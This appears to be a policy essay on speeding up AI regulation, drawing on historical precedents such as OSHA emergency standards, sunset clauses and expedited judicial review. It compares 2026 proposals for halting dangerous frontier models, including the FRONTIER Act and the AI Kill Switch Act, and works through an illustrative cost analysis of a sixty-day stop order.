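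An agency can take years to write a definition. In 2022 Congress ordered a new system for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Congress could avoid this delay by writing a rough definition into the statute, to apply until the agency replaces it.

An agency can also loosen a definition. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. Congress could let the agency add models to the definition quickly but require more evidence before it removes any. That would protect against capture but make an overly broad definition harder to correct.

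### Comments after the rule takes effect

An interim final rule takes effect without waiting for comments, but agencies sometimes never answer the comments they invite. Congress dealt with this problem for workplace safety in 1970. OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once if workers face a "grave danger". The standard also serves as a proposal for public comment, and OSHA is supposed to issue a permanent rule within six months.

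OSHA had issued ten emergency standards before its vaccine-or-test rule of November 2021. Opponents had challenged six of them in court, and only one survived. Courts therefore examine claims of an emergency, but this record may also discourage the agency from using its emergency power when it should.

The deadline can also end protection while the danger continues. In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency Covid standard for health care workers. Six months later it had no permanent rule ready, so it withdrew most of the standard in late December, as the Omicron variant was spreading. The deadline kept an emergency rule from quietly becoming permanent, but protection ended because OSHA had run out of time.

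For small technical changes, agencies can use a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone files a serious objection. Commerce could add a new test to its reporting form this way. A developer could stall the change by objecting, but Commerce would then just fall back on ordinary notice and comment.

### Fast statutes with an expiry date

In 2009 the Constitution Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Britain's Parliament, proposed safeguards for bills that have to pass quickly in *Fast-track Legislation*. It wanted ministers to explain why a bill was urgent, why each part of it needed the fast route, whether existing law was enough, whom they had consulted and how Parliament would review the law later. It also recommended that fast-tracked laws contain a sunset clause by default. Asking about each part is useful because lawmakers tend to add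 unrelated provisions to urgent bills. A bill to halt a dangerous model, for example, doesn't need a permanent ban on state AI laws.

In February 2008 the British Parliament took three days to pass a law that let the Treasury nationalise the failing bank Northern Rock. The power to take over banks expired after a year. Parliament used that year to follow ordinary procedure and write a permanent system for failing banks, which it finished days before the deadline.

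Other temporary laws have lasted much longer. In November 1974, days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was due to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting the law for about 26 years.

The Coronavirus Act 2020 shows how limited a scheduled review can be. In May 2020 prosecutors found that police had wrongly charged people in all of the first 44 cases they reviewed under the Act. In September the House of Commons held its first six-monthly review, a ninety-minute debate after which MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole. They voted 330 to 24 to keep them.

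In the United States, 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act had expiry dates. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two. It didn't seriously review one of those two until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect millions of Americans' phone records. Congress let the provision lapse briefly, then renewed it without the bulk collection. The expiry date gave opponents bargaining power, but they couldn't use it well until they knew what the government was doing.

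Reviews seem to work better when someone is assigned to prepare them. In Texas, a commission's staff spend months studying each state agency, usually every twelve years, and legislators have abolished or merged more than 80 agencies since 1977. But reviews alone don't overcome capture. Many states have used sunset reviews to decide whether to keep licensing particular occupations. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years of a state ceasing to license an occupation. Licensed workers attend the reviews to defend their licences, while consumers rarely attend.

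A sunset clause can also end a useful law by accident. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew a programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists. Senator Rand Paul objected when colleagues tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and the programme expired. Congress still hadn't restored it two years later.

For AI, it would make sense to put the expiry date on the power that could do the most damage. Congress could make the reporting duty permanent but have the power to halt models expire unless members vote to keep it. Members could then review the reports before voting.

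### Courts on a deadline

Congress can also keep judicial review but limit how long it takes. In 1957 the Supreme Court upheld a New York procedure against obscene books that guaranteed the seller a trial within a day of both sides filing their papers, and a decision within two days of the trial. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) it struck down a film licensing system partly because the law didn't guarantee an exhibitor a quick court decision.

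The government can sometimes act before holding a hearing, if one follows soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer for fifteen days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but held that the law was unconstitutional because it didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

Courts can be fast even in difficult cases. In December 2024 the Supreme Court agreed to hear TikTok's challenge to a law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the court ruled thirty days later. But Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that after so little time he lacked "the kind of certainty I would like to have". A hurried judge may trust the government, especially if some of the evidence is secret. The judge could quickly check a test result that a second laboratory had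 repeated.

### Radical optionality

Triggers and flexible definitions are part of a larger strategy that Winter and Bullock call "radical optionality". They think AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. They also think nobody knows what AI will be able to do or which rules it will need. Since building a competent regulator takes years, they want governments to start building one now while restricting developers very little.

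Their plan has several parts:

- Developers would report test results and security measures to the government, and publish their safety policies.
- Whistleblowers could report a serious danger even if no law had been broken.
- Agencies would hire more experts at better pay, and might keep a reserve of outside specialists to call in during an emergency.
- The government would test models itself and support independent testers.
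- Developers would get better standards and intelligence to protect their models from theft.

The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on these measures, because they think even a 5% chance of improving such a transition would justify the cost. They expect the burden on companies to be tiny, and describe the 2024 reporting proposal as about five companies each sending an email every few months. That description understates the work needed to prepare the emails, but they also report that none of the AI companies the proposal would have covered objected to the basic idea during the comment period.

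People who want binding limits now make the serious objection that the government might learn in March that a model is dangerous and have no power to act until Congress does. Winter and Bullock answer that much stricter policies, such as a treaty banning frontier development, have no realistic chance of passing soon, so their supporters should accept these measures and keep campaigning. But a power to halt one model is far more modest than such a treaty, and by December 2026 all three serious proposals in Congress included some version of that power.

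Others fear that officials will use whatever power they have. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk and rely on oversight by elected politicians to limit it. They also point out that a testing laboratory or a whistleblower law is hard to use against political enemies. Because of this risk, they decided not to recommend wider emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

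Their plan therefore leaves open who would act in an emergency. Officials who lack a suitable power tend to look for one in laws written for other purposes, as Commerce did with export controls. A narrow, conditional power to halt a model may be safer than leaving them to improvise.

Political control of the regulator is another problem. Bullock (2026) suggests that companies may come to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. A reader replied that the Supreme Court had just let the President dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which would make it harder to build an expert staff that stays out of politics.

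### Licences without notice and comment

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a stricter system could withstand a court challenge. Developers would need a licence before training or releasing a dangerous model, and the licence would lapse unless they renewed it. Congress would have to pass a law to create the system.

Ordinary procedure would make such a system very slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comments 30 to 180 days, and review of the final version another 90, for a total of 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to write the rule. A separate law on government paperwork requires approval for the forms developers would fill in. The approval steps Mark and Scher list add up to 208 days before the White House budget office starts its own 60-day review, and Commerce might have to repeat these steps whenever it changed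 its questions. They want Congress to exempt the licensing agency from all three requirements.

In return, the agency would need clear standards for granting or refusing a licence. It would have to decide promptly and justify any refusal, which the developer could challenge in court. These safeguards come from free speech cases such as *Freedman*. If courts treat AI models or their output as speech, a licensing system without these safeguards would probably be unconstitutional.

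The four safeguards protect a developer that the agency turns down, but they do much less for the public if the agency is too lenient. Without notice and comment, outsiders might not see the standard until it was in use, and they would struggle to challenge a licence in court. Developers would still talk to officials informally, as industry did with the EPA. The agency needs public comment on the standard, which every licence depends on, but not on individual licences. Congress could keep most of the speed by letting the first standard take effect at once, then requiring the agency to take comments and publish its answers within a few months.

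### Private regulators

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) doubts that any government agency can write technical rules fast enough, because most of the knowledge is inside AI companies. She proposes that the government set the required results and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. One required result might be that a model doesn't make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and pass its tests.

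The main check is that the government could take away a regulator's licence and, with it, all its customers. Since there would be several regulators, closing one wouldn't leave the industry unsupervised. The closest existing example Hadfield gives is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision, but it has no competitors.

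Developers would choose and pay their own regulator, so a regulator might attract customers by being lenient. Hadfield accepts this risk but thinks the threat of losing its licence would restrain a regulator. She also thinks industry would probably be no more likely to capture a private regulator than a public agency. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The official inquiry found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, yet Moody's kept its official recognition.

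Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories and paid them from a central fund, while other factories kept choosing and paying their own. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories cut pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). An AI regulator could use the same arrangement and add hardly any delay.

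For catastrophic risks, however, the government would have trouble telling a good private regulator from a bad one. It can count crashes of driverless cars, but even a lenient regulator may go years without an AI-assisted pandemic. Officials would have to repeat some of the tests themselves, which requires much of the expertise that Hadfield wants to find outside government.

Ball's proposal also uses competing private bodies under government oversight, but joining is voluntary. A developer that earns a certificate would be protected from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. A voluntary scheme needs less agreement in advance, since a developer that dislikes the standards can stay out. The private bodies might compete by lowering their standards, though Ball includes safeguards against this. People hurt by a badly supervised model might also be unable to sue its developer.

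Khan questions whether private assessors are needed at all. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them directly, probably sooner than a new private industry could. Developers would then not be paying their own examiners, though a government examiner can still be short of staff or under political pressure.

### Who could block a model

Several proposals from 2026 deal with stopping a dangerous model. The least settled is a Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan reports that it would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe ones. In September the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have to do this.

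The FRONTIER Act was more precise when Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July. A developer facing an emergency order could demand an expedited hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Congress would receive every order. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, adds that an order could stop development and internal use as well as deployment. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*).

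Trahan's summary also says that no federal official could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. That would seem to rule out another letter like the one in June, although Commerce might argue that a letter had a different purpose, such as keeping a model from a foreign army.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a model, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would also have to build the means to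 obey such an order, which any of these powers would need.

OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan analyses, would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluators could recommend changes but not block the model.

Anthropic has supported two versions of a blocking power. Khan reports that Anthropic's June framework would let the government stop or reverse a release that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can. The confidential bill that leaked in October was narrower and would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

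| Proposal | Who decides | What they must show | How long it lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The government; details unsettled | The model is unsafe | Unsettled | Federal court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | About 45 days for a provisional order; usually up to 90 for a final one, renewable | Expedited hearing, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | The model could cause catastrophic harm | Unclear | Unclear |
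| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after a government evaluation | Nothing, since the government can't block | Evaluation ends at a legal deadline | None needed |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unclear | A judge decides before any block |

Almost any frontier model *could* cause catastrophic harm in some circumstances, so the Kill Switch Act's wording might let an official stop whichever company he disliked. A requirement that the harm be "imminent" is harder to abuse, but a model may be dangerous for months before anyone can show that a particular attack is close.

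The proposals also differ in whether a model is available while a decision is pending. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model is off the market while the developer appeals. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, it stays available until a judge agrees with the government. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release its model if the evaluators miss their deadline. Khan observes that this makes the requirement weakest when the evaluators are busiest. It would also make underfunding the evaluators an easy way to get a model released. Khan suggests a limited extension instead.

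### A sixty-day stop order

Suppose Congress gave Commerce a power with these limits:

1. Commerce may halt a model only under a published standard. A laboratory independent of the developer must have found that it gives novices dangerous help they can't get from other available models or tools.
2. Commerce publishes its reasons within five days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
3. A judge hears the case within fourteen days. By then a second laboratory must have repeated the result, and Commerce has to prove its case.
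4. The order expires after sixty days unless Commerce returns to court with new evidence.

In this illustrative example, the shutdown costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day. If the alarm is true, each day the model stays on the market carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. The developer needs 35 days to fix the model either way.

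When an alarm is real, Commerce halts the model on the first evening. The second laboratory confirms the result, and the judge upholds the order on day 14. The repaired model passes both laboratories' tests on day 35 and returns to the market.

In a false alarm, the second laboratory finds that an older public model helps novices just as much. The judge ends the order on day 14.

| Procedure | Total cost, true alarm | Total cost, false alarm |
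|---|---|---|
| No order | $3.5 billion | $0 |
| Stop order with a hearing on day 14 | $1.75 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Stop order with no hearing | $1.75 billion | $3 billion |
| No halt until a court agrees on day 14 | $2.45 billion | $0 |

Without a hearing, a false alarm lasts all sixty days, so Commerce should act only if it is at least 63% sure that the danger is real. With the hearing, 29% is enough. The court's check makes it reasonable to act sooner and on weaker evidence, because a false alarm will end sooner. If the judge gets one case in five wrong, whether or not the danger is real, the threshold with a hearing rises from 29% to 43%.

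Commerce should act before the court rules if the chance that the alarm is true, multiplied by the daily harm, exceeds the daily cost of the shutdown. Here, that chance must be above 50%. If the harm were $1 billion a day, a 5% chance would be enough.

Commerce could enforce the order through Hadfield's proposed registry for frontier models. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so suspending its registration would quickly stop most sales, though not the use of downloaded copies. Renewals could become routine, as they did with British terrorism law, so Commerce would need a new test result for each one.

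Commerce might also lift a weak order on day 13, before the judge could rule on it, and issue another a month later. Congress could make this harder by letting a developer claim compensation for an order that never met the standard. The court would then still have a claim to decide after the model was back on sale.
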